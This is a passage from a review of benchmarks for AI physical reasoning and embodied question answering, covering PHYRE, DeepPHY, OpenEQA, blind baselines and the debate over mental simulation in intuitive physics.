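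I-PHYRE has 40 games in four groups. Systems train only on the basic games, which cover ideas such as support, springs and seesaws. The other groups add distracting blocks, combine ideas from several basic games, or require the player to guide more than one ball. A player who succeeds earns 1,000 points, minus 1 for each second and 10 for each block removed.

The researchers let systems plan everything in advance, decide step by step, or make a plan and revise it after each removal. They also had 46 people play. Systems trained on the basic games did much worse than people on the other three groups, so the difficulty with new puzzles seen in PHYRE also appeared in this game.

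### Vision-language models on the puzzles: DeepPHY

In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 vision-language models, with no special training, on six sets of physics puzzles, including PHYRE and I-PHYRE. Because such models are bad at naming exact coordinates, they simplified the moves. For PHYRE's one-ball puzzles, they laid a 5 by 5 grid over the picture and let the model choose a cell and one of five ball sizes, for 125 possible moves. For I-PHYRE, they numbered the blocks and let the model list which to remove and when. Each model had ten attempts and, after each failure, saw a picture of what had happened.

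| Solved (%) | PHYRE, first attempt | PHYRE, within ten | I-PHYRE, first attempt | I-PHYRE, within ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.1 | 7.6 | 20.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-o3 | 2.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 16.4 | 25.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude 4.0 Opus | 1.1 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 1.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 45.0 |

Every model solved fewer than 4% of the PHYRE puzzles at the first attempt. GPT-o3 did best within ten attempts, at 23.1%, about three times the rate of random moves. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the best I-PHYRE score of 81.7%, which they take as a sign that the leading models can plan a sequence of timed steps. But much of the difference comes from the I-PHYRE games being easier. Random moves solve 62.5% of them within ten attempts, and several models did worse than that. The smallest Qwen model solved 35.8% at the first attempt and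 only 38.3% after ten, so it gained little from retrying, while random play benefits from trying different moves.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the result of a move before making it. This lowered GPT-o3's scores slightly, to 21.4% on PHYRE and 76.7% on I-PHYRE. They conclude that the models can describe physical events without being able to use the description to control them. But the prediction step raised Claude 4.0 Sonnet's PHYRE score from 2.5% to 12.9%.

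### Does the coarse grid leave every puzzle solvable?

Some puzzles probably have no solution among the model's 125 moves. Each grid cell is about 51 pixels wide, and the model can put the ball only at its centre. PHYRE checks that each puzzle has a solution when the ball can be placed freely, and some solutions work only within an area barely wider than a pixel. Xu and colleagues don't report checking whether the 125 moves include a solution to each puzzle, but their random player makes a rough check possible.

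In DeepPHY, a random player solved only 22.7% of the puzzles at least once over five runs of ten attempts. If every puzzle had at least one working move on the grid, the player would have at least a 1 in 125 chance of finding it on each attempt, and in 50 attempts it would solve at least 1 − (124/125)⁵⁰, or about 33%, of the puzzles. To match the observed 22.7%, at least three puzzles in ten must have no working move on the grid.

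This assumes that the random player chose evenly among all 125 moves, and that Xu and colleagues' "Pass@5" refers to five full runs, as their other numbers imply. GPT-o3 solved 33.5% of the puzzles at least once in five runs, so at least a third have a working move. Its 23.1% score could therefore mean that it solved anywhere from about a third to about two thirds of the puzzles that the grid allowed it to solve. The models still did poorly, especially at the first attempt, but less poorly than one would think from the score alone.

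### A perfect score at billiards

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored 100% on DeepPHY's billiards task. Random moves scored 48%, and the much stronger GPT-o3 scored 26%. The task was to pocket the nine-ball within 15 shots, always hitting the lowest-numbered ball first. The model chose one of three speeds and one of nine places to strike the cue ball. The program aimed each shot, which removed much of the skill.

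Xu and colleagues found that the models mostly hit the ball as hard as possible and rarely used spin to control where the cue ball went next. The starting layout was the same in every game and GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same answers each time, so a crude method that happened to work on that layout worked in all 100 games. The score is therefore close to one success repeated 100 times, and the same method might well fail if the balls were arranged differently.

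### Newer models and a harder kind of throw

The models tested in DeepPHY are now old, and newer ones are better at some of the skills the puzzles need. GPT-5.5 could often predict where billiard balls would end up in the 2026 test described earlier. But solving a puzzle also requires placing the move accurately. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026) tested models on point-and-click puzzle games. GPT-5 Mini understood the scenes, planned sensibly and changed its approach after failures, but its clicks often landed well away from the target. Two other models, UI-Tars and Qwen2.5, clicked accurately but planned badly. A low score on a puzzle with free placement can therefore come from poor aim. DeepPHY's grid avoids that problem but makes some puzzles impossible.

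*PhyDEX* (2026) has the same basic structure as PHYRE, in that the player acts and physics then determines the outcome. A robot arm must throw an object to a place it can't reach, so it must judge the object's mass, its friction and where its weight is centred. The benchmark has nine tasks, some with several destinations or moving ones. Three robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, each succeeded less than 3% of the time. Telling them the object's true physical properties roughly doubled their success, so not knowing those properties was part of the problem, but most failures happened before the robot had thrown anything.

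## Moving through a home to answer questions: embodied question answering

A PHYRE player can see every relevant object before acting. In embodied question answering (EQA), the agent usually starts in a different room from the object it is asked about, so it has to work out where to look before it can answer.

### "What colour is the car?"

Das and colleagues introduced the task with a question about a car. The agent might start in a bedroom, with only the question and the view from its camera. It has to know what a car looks like and that people usually keep cars in garages. Then, without being given the steps, it has to find a way out of the house, reach the garage and look at the car.

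The houses came from a large collection that people had furnished with an online interior-design tool. Das and colleagues kept those that three reviewers all judged realistic and that had at least a kitchen, a living room, a dining room and a bedroom. The agent is a cylinder one metre high. It can move forward by up to 25 centimetres or turn by 9 degrees, so a full turn takes 40 actions.

As in CLEVR, a program writes the questions from a record of the scene. For the question about the car's colour, it lists the objects in the house, keeps those that occur only once, and looks up the colour. If a house has two cars, the program skips the question. Das and colleagues defined nine types of question, including counting and comparing distances, but their first dataset used only four. These ask which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour it is in a named room, and what is on, above,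 below or next to it. Each concerns a single object, so the researchers could compute the shortest route to it and use that as a training example.

Some questions have predictable answers. Refrigerators are nearly always in kitchens, so an agent could say which room the refrigerator is in without moving. To remove such questions, Das and colleagues collected each question's answers across all the houses and measured how evenly they were spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 if the answer is the same in every house and 1 if all the answers are equally common. They dropped questions that scored below 0.5 and questions that applied to fewer than four houses.

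That threshold is lenient. Under the usual definition, a question with two possible answers scores about 0.53 when the same answer is right in 88% of houses, so it passes.

The first version of the paper describes 5,281 questions about 767 houses, and none of the test houses appear in training. Later papers give 8,985 questions, apparently because the researchers revised the data.

### A planner and a controller

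Das and colleagues' agent uses two networks to navigate. The planner chooses whether to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The controller then uses each new view to either repeat the planner's choice, up to five times, or hand control back. The planner therefore makes fewer decisions on a long walk, which makes it easier to learn which of them led to a good result. Once the planner stops, an answering network uses the last five views to rank 172 possible answers.

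In the first of two training stages, the navigator learned to copy the shortest route to the object. It started ten steps from the object in the first round and ten steps further back in each later round. The answering network trained separately on the views along those routes.

The two parts then worked badly together because the navigator made mistakes. The answering network received views unlike any it had trained on, and sometimes the object wasn't in them. In the second stage, the researchers left the answering network unchanged and let the navigator learn by trial and error. The navigator earned 5 points when the answer was right and a small reward for each forward step towards the object.

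Das and colleagues scored the agent by the average rank it gave the right answer, so lower is better. After both training stages, the agent scored 3.13, 2.99 and 3.22 when it started 10, 30 and 50 actions from the object. When the answering network instead received the views along the shortest route, it scored 3.21. The agent did slightly better finding its own way, except from the furthest start, where the scores were nearly equal. Das and colleagues attribute this to the shortest route leading to the object but not necessarily to the best view of it.

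The answering network also depended heavily on the kind of view it had trained on. It did worse with views from routes that people had steered than with views from the shortest routes (3.51 against 3.26). People tend to stop as soon as they can tell the answer, when the object is still small and surrounded by clutter, while the shortest routes usually end with the object filling most of the picture.

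The agent was much worse at navigating than at answering. From the furthest start, it finished on average one centimetre closer to the object than it began, while people steering the same agent finished 2.85 metres closer. It is odd that an agent could get almost no closer to the object and still rank the right answer about third out of 172. A blind baseline might have explained this, but the comparison did not include one.

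### Answering without seeing the house

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues supplied one. They tested methods that never saw a house:

- Always giving the most common answer in the training data was right 17.15% of the time.
- Looking up the same question in the training data, or the one with the most words in common, and giving its most common answer was right 48.45% of the time. If most sofas in the training houses were brown, for instance, this method would say that any sofa is brown.
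- A slightly more refined model turned each word of the question into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and learned to predict the answer from the average. Its score was 50.34%, according to Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*.

The best navigating agent at the time was Neural Modular Control, a later system by Das and several of the same colleagues that breaks a search into subgoals. It answered 53.58% of questions correctly when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.32% when it started 50 steps away. It beat the blind word-average model only from the nearest start. That start is less than a metre from the object on average, and the agent can often see the answer without moving.

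Anand and colleagues found two causes. Although the test houses were new, 927 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data. The answers were also still unevenly distributed after the filtering, with brown, grey or black being the right answer to 59% of all questions.

They also measured how much good navigation could add. With the views from an ideal route, two versions of the answering system scored 55.9% and 56.5%. This was only about six points better than answering without looking, so the test could show little benefit from searching. A better image network might have gained more from the ideal views, so the questions were probably not the only limit.

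Wu and colleagues replied that the answer score should not be the only measure. They proposed giving equal weight to how much closer the agent gets to the object, since a blind model can't score well on that. They also built a simpler agent, which trained without trial and error.

| | Correct from 10 steps away (%) | Correct from 50 steps away (%) | Metres closer to the object, from 50 steps away |
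|---|---|---|---|
| Word-average model (blind) | 50.34 | 50.34 | −0.44 |
| Planner and controller, both stages | 50.21 | 40.76 | 1.51 |
| Neural Modular Control | 53.58 | 44.32 | 1.70 |
| Wu and colleagues' agent | 52.91 | 47.29 | 2.36 |

The blind model doesn't move, and its navigation score of −0.44 comes from random walking. These scores separate the agents from the blind model, as Wu and colleagues argue, but they don't make the test a good measure of finding answers, because the three agents that got closer to the object from 50 steps away answered worse than the blind model. The object was 11 metres away on average, so even the best of these agents finished more than 8 metres from it.

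Wu and colleagues then tried an easier version of the task. They placed up to five marker objects, such as a mailbox and a tripod, in each new house, and let the agent practise finding them before the test. The agent got 3.39 metres closer from the furthest start and answered 48.83% of questions correctly, still below the blind score.

### OpenEQA: people's questions about real buildings

Large language models changed what these tests could ask, because they can write open-ended answers and grade them. In 2024, *OpenEQA*, by Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, replaced the program-written questions with 1,636 written by people, and the designed houses with videos and 3D scans of more than 180 real homes, offices and other buildings.

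The question writers watched a recorded tour of a building and imagined themselves as users of an AI assistant. They asked things like "Is the microwave door propped open?" and "Where can I store the house key?" Two other people checked each question and threw out any that were ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly answered.

The benchmark has two parts. In the memory part, the system answers from the recorded tour, as an assistant in a pair of smart glasses might. In the active part, the agent has to explore the building, so this part reuses only the 557 questions about buildings that a simulator can render.

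A free-form answer can be correct in many ways, so GPT-4 compares it with the human answer and gives it a grade *g* from 1 to 5. The score is the average of (*g* − 1) ÷ 4, expressed as a percentage. An answer graded 3 contributes 50% to this average, and a wrong one contributes 0%. On 300 sampled answers, GPT-4's grades had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of four human graders, whose correlations with one another were 0.91 to 0.93. The correlation with human grades fell below 0.7 when GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 did the grading.

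| Score (%) | Memory part | Active part |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4V, given frames from the video | 49.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, given written captions of the frames | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4, given only the question | 33.5 | 35.5 |

GPT-4V's scores come from a sample of the questions. The human score for the active part comes from people who watched the recorded tours, so it doesn't measure how well people explore.

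Text-only GPT-4 did so well because much about homes is predictable. In the active part, GPT-4V beat it by only about six points, partly because the exploration program covered the whole building regardless of the question, so GPT-4V received many irrelevant frames. The captioned version's scores also come partly from the text-only model, because Majumdar and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as an error and substituted the text-only model's guess whenever a system refused. GPT-4 systems that worked from descriptions refused up to 55% of the time.

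All the systems were weakest on questions about where things are. Meta's announcement of *OpenEQA* (2024) gives the example of someone watching television on the living-room couch who asks which room is directly behind them. The models named rooms more or less at random, even though they had the video.

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Most later papers on the active part use a subset of 184 questions. *FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4V at 41.8% and 3D-Mem, a 2025 system that keeps snapshots of the areas it has explored, at 52.6%. The paper's own agent scored 49.0%. It asks a language model which rooms are worth searching and treats doorways as promising places to explore next.

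Newer general-purpose models far outperformed these specialised systems. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (November 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon, exploring alone and limited to 40 actions, scored 84.5%. The paper's own system, which combines the reports of several explorers, scored 84.4%. Four other leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between about 68% and 78%, and answering from the question alone scored 38.9%.

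The best agents are therefore about level with the 85.1% that people scored after watching the tours. The comparison is loose, because people answered all 557 questions and didn't have to explore. But Gemini 4 Argon scored more than 45 points above the question-only score, which is strong evidence that it answers from what it finds in the building. The agents of 2018 couldn't show this. The improvement seems to come mostly from better underlying models, since Gemini 4 Argon needed no special system for exploring.

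Progress on the memory part is harder to track. *Memory Tree Guided Key Frame Querying for Efficient 3D Question Answering* (2026) lists scores of 62.0% for GPT-4o with 12 frames of the tour and 66.8% with three well-chosen frames. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which is old. *3DZip* (2026) reports only the questions based on videos, because the camera records needed to recreate the other tours are no longer public. OpenAI has also withdrawn the version of GPT-4 that many groups used as the judge, so *SplatReasoner* (2026) had to use a different judge for some of its experiments. Scores from different years can therefore be based on different questions and different judges.

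### Did the agent see the answer?

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent found the evidence for it. In *Beyond the Destination*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to score both. Their benchmark, EXPRESS-Bench, has 2,044 questions about scans of real buildings. A language model wrote each question from the view at the end of a recorded route, and people filtered the results. A judge grades the answer from 1 to 5, then gives a grounding mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the agent's last view is relevant to the question and consistent with its answer. The final score multiplies the two, so an agent that names the right colour while looking at a blank wall scores zero.

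Without the grounding mark, Jiang and colleagues' own agent, Fine-EQA, scored 63.95, and an agent that explored at random scored almost as well, at 62.75. With the mark, they scored 40.55 and 36.95. The grounding check uses only the last view, so an agent that saw the answer in the kitchen and then walked into the hall would lose its marks.

Without the grounding mark, a language model with no visual input scored 59.15 and people scored 83.99. The blind model's score looks higher than it is because the lowest grade earns 20 points out of 100. On OpenEQA's scale, where a wrong answer earns zero, the blind model would score about 49, Fine-EQA 55 and people 80. Even after this adjustment, the questions seem easier to guess than OpenEQA's, although the benchmark was meant to stop agents from answering without looking.

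Later papers have mostly dropped the grounding mark, the part that made EXPRESS-Bench useful. Zhang and colleagues report 68.7 for their agent and compare it with Fine-EQA's ungrounded score of 63.95. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) raised the record to 78.81 in November 2026, also labelled as an ungrounded score. These results show that agents now give better answers, but they don't measure how many of those answers rest on something the agent saw.

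### Answering without arriving

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, more completely separated walking from answering. Their November 2026 test sends an agent through a simulated house to find an object such as a sink. Afterwards it answers multiple-choice questions about other things on the way, for example whether it saw a sofa before or after a houseplant. A program wrote the questions from reference routes to the object, which passed through anywhere from one room to four or more. The researchers asked one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the same 800 questions each time and changed only its input.

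| What the model received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer options only | 39.0 |
| The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4 |
| Its own views while searching | 45.5 |
| Views from the reference route | 57.4 |

Chance level was 33.0%. The searching agent never reached its target in 200 attempts, and moved about one metre on average before the run ended. It still answered as many questions correctly as the same model did without any images, and its answer score alone would not have revealed its failure to navigate.

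The searching agent and the model without images have nearly identical average scores because their differences on individual question types happen to cancel out, so the similar averages don't mean that the agent ignored its views. On questions about which room something was in, the model without images scored 65.0% and the searching agent 46.3%. The agent did better on questions about whether an object had gone out of view by the end of the trip, scoring 61.8% against 36.3%.

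Garg and colleagues also audited their own questions and found several shortcuts and faults:

- Four of the eight types of question were largely answerable from text. The model got 60.3% of the before-or-after questions right from the answer options alone, without reading the question.
- For "How many different rooms did the robot enter?", the benchmark supplied a set of pictures from the reference route, and the number of pictures often equalled the number of rooms. Counting the pictures without looking at them would score 59.5%. The model scored 68.1% with the reference views, so much of that score may have come from counting pictures.
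- For questions about an object going out of view, the supplied pictures showed only moments when the object was visible and left out the later one without it. The model did worse with these "ideal" views (39.6%) than with its own.

The 57.4% is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the missing evidence was worth. The stopping rule also put the searching agent at a disadvantage. The program ended a run after eight actions in a row without a change of position, even if the agent was turning or looking up or down. It ended 172 of the 200 runs this way.

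The main limitation is that the researchers tested only small models. Qwen3-VL-4B chose each action from the current view alone and had no record of where it had been. A second model, built for robot tasks, also reached no targets. Stronger models do reach their targets. On the interactive part of *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the tasks and answered 74% of the questions correctly. Several smaller models in the same test kept moderate answer scores while completing almost no tasks. The warning about answer scores therefore applies to weak agents in more than one benchmark, but these results don't show that the best agents of 2026 answer without looking.

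### How little physics is involved

Meta described EQA as a way to probe whether an agent "really understands what is going on in the world around them". That description is fair if it means knowing what is in a building and where, but it doesn't fit physical understanding as this field uses the term, which concerns how objects behave.

A standard EQA agent can't pass through walls or furniture, but that is the only physical rule it meets. Nothing falls, tips over or spills. The rest of the task is search, recognition and knowledge of homes, such as the fact that bathrobes hang in bathrooms. A few OpenEQA questions come closer to testing physical understanding, such as whether another cookie jar would fit on the shelf. Answering that requires judging size and space, but not predicting motion. Others ask how to cool down a room or where to store a key, which a system can often answer from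 general knowledge. These functional questions were the easiest for the systems of 2024.

The questions in *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) are more about actions and their results, but answering them involves no movement. The benchmark has 1,766 multiple-choice questions about 711 still images, mostly from robots' cameras. Some are about what is likely to happen next or whether a task is finished. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, got 83.4% right. Yang and Fernando name spatial and procedural reasoning, event prediction and inferring intentions as persistent weaknesses. Yet on the multiple-choice questions the best model scored 86.8% on event prediction and 92.1% on intentions, both above its average. It was much weaker on the order of events (46.7%) and on planning a path (60.0%), but judging by the scores, each of those categories probably has only about 15 questions, too few for a firm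 conclusion.

Interactive question answering, which Daniel Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires more of the agent than EQA does. To say whether there are any apples in the fridge, the agent has to go to the fridge, open it and look inside. It has to understand that a closed door can hide things and that opening it will change what the agent can see. In OpenEQA, Majumdar and colleagues limited the agent to moving around, for simplicity, but note that a later version could let it open doors and cabinets. One of their examples is a robot that searches a home for cayenne pepper, and in many kitchens it would have to open a cupboard.

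Even interactive question answering involves little physics. The simulated agent opens a fridge by choosing an "open" command, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to grip the handle and pull hard enough to break the seal.

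## Arguments over what a simulated test can show

Every simulated test leaves out some real-world physics, and researchers disagree about how much the omissions matter. A fridge that opens on command is a typical example. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) note in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that doors are so hard to model that most video-game designers make them work by magic.

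### The case for simple scenes

Supporters of simulation argue that it lets researchers control the scenes, know the correct answers and identify exactly why a system fails. CLEVR swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders and changed nothing else, so the swap explained why the best system's accuracy fell. Nobody could collect two sets of photographs that differ only in this way.

Defenders can add that failure on a simple scene is informative even when success is not. A system may pass by using a shortcut, but one that can't tell which of two plain cubes is further away probably can't judge distance in a cluttered kitchen either. This argument assumes that the simple scene is the real task with some difficulties removed, and people themselves show how that assumption can be wrong.

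Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, discuss an experiment in which volunteers predicted where the weight of a swinging pendulum would go once its string was cut. When they drew the path, they did very badly, often getting even its general shape wrong. They were much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch the weight. The physics was the same in both tasks, but a tester who had used only the drawings would have concluded that people have little idea how a released weight moves.

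Answer formats can also mislead testers about models. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, a model that had learned to move a block by giving two numbers, one for sideways movement and one for upward movement, often kept giving two when a new task called for one. Its average reward was 5.4 out of 20, but 12.8 when counting only answers in the right format, so about half of the shortfall came from formatting errors.

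Unfamiliar images cause a similar problem. A model trained mostly on photographs may misread a rendered scene and fail for a reason that would never arise in a real kitchen. The tester can check by asking the model to list the objects and their positions, or by supplying the coordinates, as Dan did with CLEVR-like scenes. If the model still fails when it has the correct layout, the unfamiliar images aren't the cause.

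Plain scenes also remove context that lets people use their everyday knowledge. Davis and Marcus give the example of a baseball pitch. Someone who estimates the ball's speed and angle by eye will predict its path poorly, and will do better by remembering that professional pitchers usually throw near the batter. A system that relies on such knowledge would fail in an empty simulated world. That failure would show a gap in its physics but would not reliably predict how well the system does at a baseball game.

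### How far to trust the answer key

Physics engines make mistakes. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, by Davis and Marcus, cites a 2007 comparison by Boeing and Bräunl in which all seven engines tested got some simple problems about solid objects obviously wrong. For example, all seven predicted that three balls dropped exactly on top of one another would stack. This is mathematically correct for perfectly aligned balls, but the slightest misalignment would bring a real stack down.

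Other errors arise because engines divide time into steps. Suppose you hold one compact disc flat and drop another onto it from a metre above. The falling disc arrives at about 4.5 metres per second. If the engine's steps are longer than about a third of a millisecond, the disc can be above the other at one step and below it at the next, and the engine misses the collision.

A simulator's results are correct by definition within its own world. That is enough for PHYRE, where the player tries to make something happen in that world, but not for a claim about real physics. Testers can reduce the risk of error by discarding items whose outcome changes when an object moves slightly, much as PHYRE's designers did with their solutions, or by running each scene in a second engine. Most of the tests described so far use a few solid objects for a few seconds, which engines handle fairly well, but errors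 are a bigger worry with liquids. In another comparison by Boeing and Bräunl, three accepted methods of simulating water gave completely different paths for the same underwater robot.

### A physics engine in the head

Using an engine as the examiner would make more sense if people had something like one themselves. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that they do. In their theory, an "intuitive physics engine" in the mind moves a scene forward in small steps, using rules that are only approximately right. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a chapter that Battaglia and Tenenbaum also co-wrote, explain how this would work for a tower of blocks:

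1. The person sees the blocks but is slightly unsure where each one is.
2. The mind makes several versions of the tower, each with the blocks in slightly different places.
3. It runs each version forward.
4. The share of versions that fall becomes the person's estimate. If eight of ten fall, the person thinks the tower has about an 80% chance of falling.

In the 2013 experiments, this model matched people's judgments of stability better than simple rules such as judging a tower by its height. It also matched their judgments about which way a tower would fall and which blocks a bump would knock off a table, while no single rule did well on every task. The model made some of the same mistakes as people, such as rating one stable tower as unstable because almost any small shift would have brought it down. Later studies suggest that people run only about one to six simulations per judgment.

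Eye movements support the theory too. When Gerstenberg and colleagues asked people whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate, people looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the first. They didn't do this when asked only about what had happened. CLEVRER's counterfactual questions require imagining the same kind of event.

### The critics' case

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but think simulation is a small part of how people reason about physical things. Davis and colleagues give the example of a shirt in a locked suitcase that an airline loses. Three days later, the suitcase turns up in the wrong city, battered but still locked. You can't simulate its journey, because you don't know what happened on it, but you can still conclude that the shirt is inside by applying the rule that things in a closed container stay there.

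Some of the best evidence for this view comes from an experiment by simulation theorists. People watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. When every possible path reached the same target first, people gave the right answer much sooner than the simulation model predicted. They seem to have noticed that the layout allowed only one answer.

Davis and Marcus also point to the many errors people make, for example about balance beams. Smith and colleagues reply that most of these errors come from studies that use abstract diagrams or ask about principles, which may draw on a separate kind of reasoning. That reply fits the pendulum experiment well. But a balance beam is also a kind of tower, and the program that built the towers for the 2013 experiments would sometimes have built one. Davis and Marcus argue that the theory can't make general, testable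 predictions until it specifies which problems people solve by simulation.

In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) looked for predictions that any version of the theory would have to make, and ran three experiments.

- If people simulate a falling tower, they should keep track of its blocks. The researchers showed 100 people an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of fallen blocks, only one of which had the right set. People chose correctly 45% of the time, where chance was 25%. When the wrong pictures had one block missing, they were right 59% of the time.
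- A simulation moves everything forward together, so it should get the order of events right. Sixty people watched the first two seconds of scenes in which, for example, two balls rolled down separate ramps, and said which would land first. They were right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.
- In a set of simulations, "the cannonball hits the sphere and the sphere lands on the grass" can't happen more often than "the sphere lands on the grass". Yet 60 people rated the longer description about 7 percentage points more likely on average. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

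The block experiment is the weakest of the three. The original tower stayed on the screen, so people could have compared the blocks without imagining any fall, and someone could simulate a collapse correctly without then checking which blocks were present. The ramp experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers chose scenes that would mislead people, such as ones where the ball that would land second was ahead when the clip stopped. But random errors in a simulation should push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. People were probably using a rule such as "the ball in front lands first".

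Simulation theorists have a good answer to the conjunction fallacy. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, suggest that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. A question about the sphere alone doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people leave it out. Let *H* be the event that the cannonball hits the sphere, *G* the event that the sphere lands on the grass, and *s* the chance that a person includes the cannonball. The estimate for the sphere alone is then:

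*p*(*G*) = *s* × [*p*(*H*) × *p*(*G* if hit) + (1 − *p*(*H*)) × *p*(*G* if not hit)] + (1 − *s*) × *p*(*G* if not hit)

Suppose the sphere is falling towards a hole. The cannonball has a 70% chance of hitting it. The sphere has an 80% chance of landing on the grass if it is hit, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and the total chance of landing on the grass is 56% + 0.3 × 5% = 57.5%. But if one person in five forgets the cannonball, so that *s* is 0.8, the average estimate of the total chance is only 0.8 × 57.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 47%. A hit followed by a landing on the grass then seems 9 points more likely than landing on the grass at all.

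Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes, including some in which the fallacy should shrink or disappear, and report an excellent fit. They adjusted only one number, *s*, and took the other probabilities from people's own ratings. The fit is strong evidence that people leave the cannonball out, but weaker evidence that they simulate the rest, because someone who used rules of thumb and ignored the cannonball would produce the same pattern. The model also doesn't explain why people got the order of the rolling balls wrong. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation with mental shortcuts, and the theory seems more likely to develop in that direction.

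### What the dispute means for test design

If Battaglia and colleagues are right, a test built on a physics engine measures something central to human understanding. People would use one mental engine to predict, explain, imagine alternatives and choose actions, so a system that simulates as people do should be good at all of these.

If Davis and Marcus are right, such tests concentrate on the questions that suit simulation, which ask what a few solid objects in full view will do next. Davis and colleagues make this criticism of the psychology experiments, and it also applies to much of Physion and PHYRE. A system with an excellent simulator but no rules about containers could score highly on both and be unable to tell whether a shirt is still in a suitcase.

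Testers could fix this while still using physics engines. A program could put marbles in a box, close the lid, shake the box violently and ask whether the marbles are still inside. Making the video takes only one run, and the answer is certain. A viewer who can't see the marbles would have no hope of simulating every collision.

Whether a system simulates physics or follows rules matters less for scoring, because it can have physical understanding either way. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if the core ones apply to a wide variety of situations. Success on new scenes therefore can't show which method a system uses.

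### Acting or watching

In 2005 Linda Smith and Michael Gasser set out the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence develops as an agent with a body acts in the world and senses the results. The opposing view is that an AI can learn without a body by watching enough video, at least when it comes to intuitive physics. The main evidence for this view is Garrido and colleagues' results with V-JEPA.

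If watching is enough, scores should keep rising with more or better video, and a record of the agent's own actions should add little. Under the embodiment hypothesis, systems that only watch should stop improving, most noticeably on tasks where they have to choose an action. Systems that try things out should need less data and apply more of what they learn to new tasks.

Research on babies gives some support to each side. By about three months, babies seem to know that hidden objects still exist, even though they can hardly pick anything up, so acting on objects can't be the source of everything they know. But Smith and colleagues note that later physical knowledge develops along with skills such as grasping. They also report that the brain areas that respond most to physical events are in regions involved in planning movements and using tools.

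Machine experiments haven't settled the matter, because the ones described so far barely tested acting. The model that Su and colleagues trained on children's videos learned only by watching, so the embodiment hypothesis wouldn't predict much improvement. They suggest BabyView, a dataset that includes measurements of the camera's motion. In the block-tower study, models that learned by trial and error generalised no better than models that copied correct examples. But each trial-and-error model saw one picture, named a move and received a number as its reward. It never watched the tower fall, as a baby playing with blocks would.

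Simulation would allow a fairer experiment, in which one system chose actions in a simulated room while another received exactly the same video without choosing anything. If the first did better on new tasks, the difference could only come from choosing its actions.

### Having an ability and using it

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. Davis and Marcus quote a story by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson in which she failed to use what she knew. Lawson, a regular scuba diver, offered to fetch lead weight belts from a boat for herself and two friends. She put on her own belt, took another in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She had carried such belts for years and understood afterwards what had happened, so a written test would have shown that she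 knew lead makes divers sink.

Models can also hold information that they don't use. In the block-tower study, researchers could accurately read a tower's stability from the models' internal activity, but neither training method led the models to use this information to answer reliably on new tasks. Similarly, on IntPhys 2, a small network added to V-JEPA extracted far more information than V-JEPA's surprise scores revealed.

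Holding information is much less of an achievement than having an ability, though. A photograph of a tower may also contain everything needed to work out whether it will fall, but the photograph doesn't understand towers. The added network learns from labelled examples and may work out much of the answer itself. Researchers can check this by training the same kind of network on the activity of an untrained model. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence that the trained model has learned something about towers.

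A low score therefore shows that a system didn't use an ability under the conditions of the test. To conclude that it lacks the ability, a tester has to change the conditions. For example, testing GPT-5.4 on billiards without giving it extra time to reason would have badly underestimated what it could do. But test conditions become a less plausible explanation if a system fails in every format, even with time to reason and a clear view of the scene. And someone choosing a robot to load a dishwasher cares whether it drops the plates, rather than whether it contains information about where they will land.

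### When a score measures physical understanding

Before calling a score a measure of physical understanding, a tester has to show several things about the test:

- **The answer key is right about the world.** The engine's outcome should survive small changes to the scene and agree with real objects where anyone can check.
- **A system can't get the score without the ability.** The blindfold study showed how badly a test of embodied question answering failed here. Pairs of scenes that differ in one physical detail are a stronger check than a blind baseline.
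- **A system with the ability can get the score.** High human scores are the usual evidence. DeepPHY's version of PHYRE fell short on this, because no available move could solve some of the puzzles.
- **Irrelevant changes don't matter.** V-JEPA 2's surprise scores changed when researchers shifted the colours of a clip, which has nothing to do with physics.
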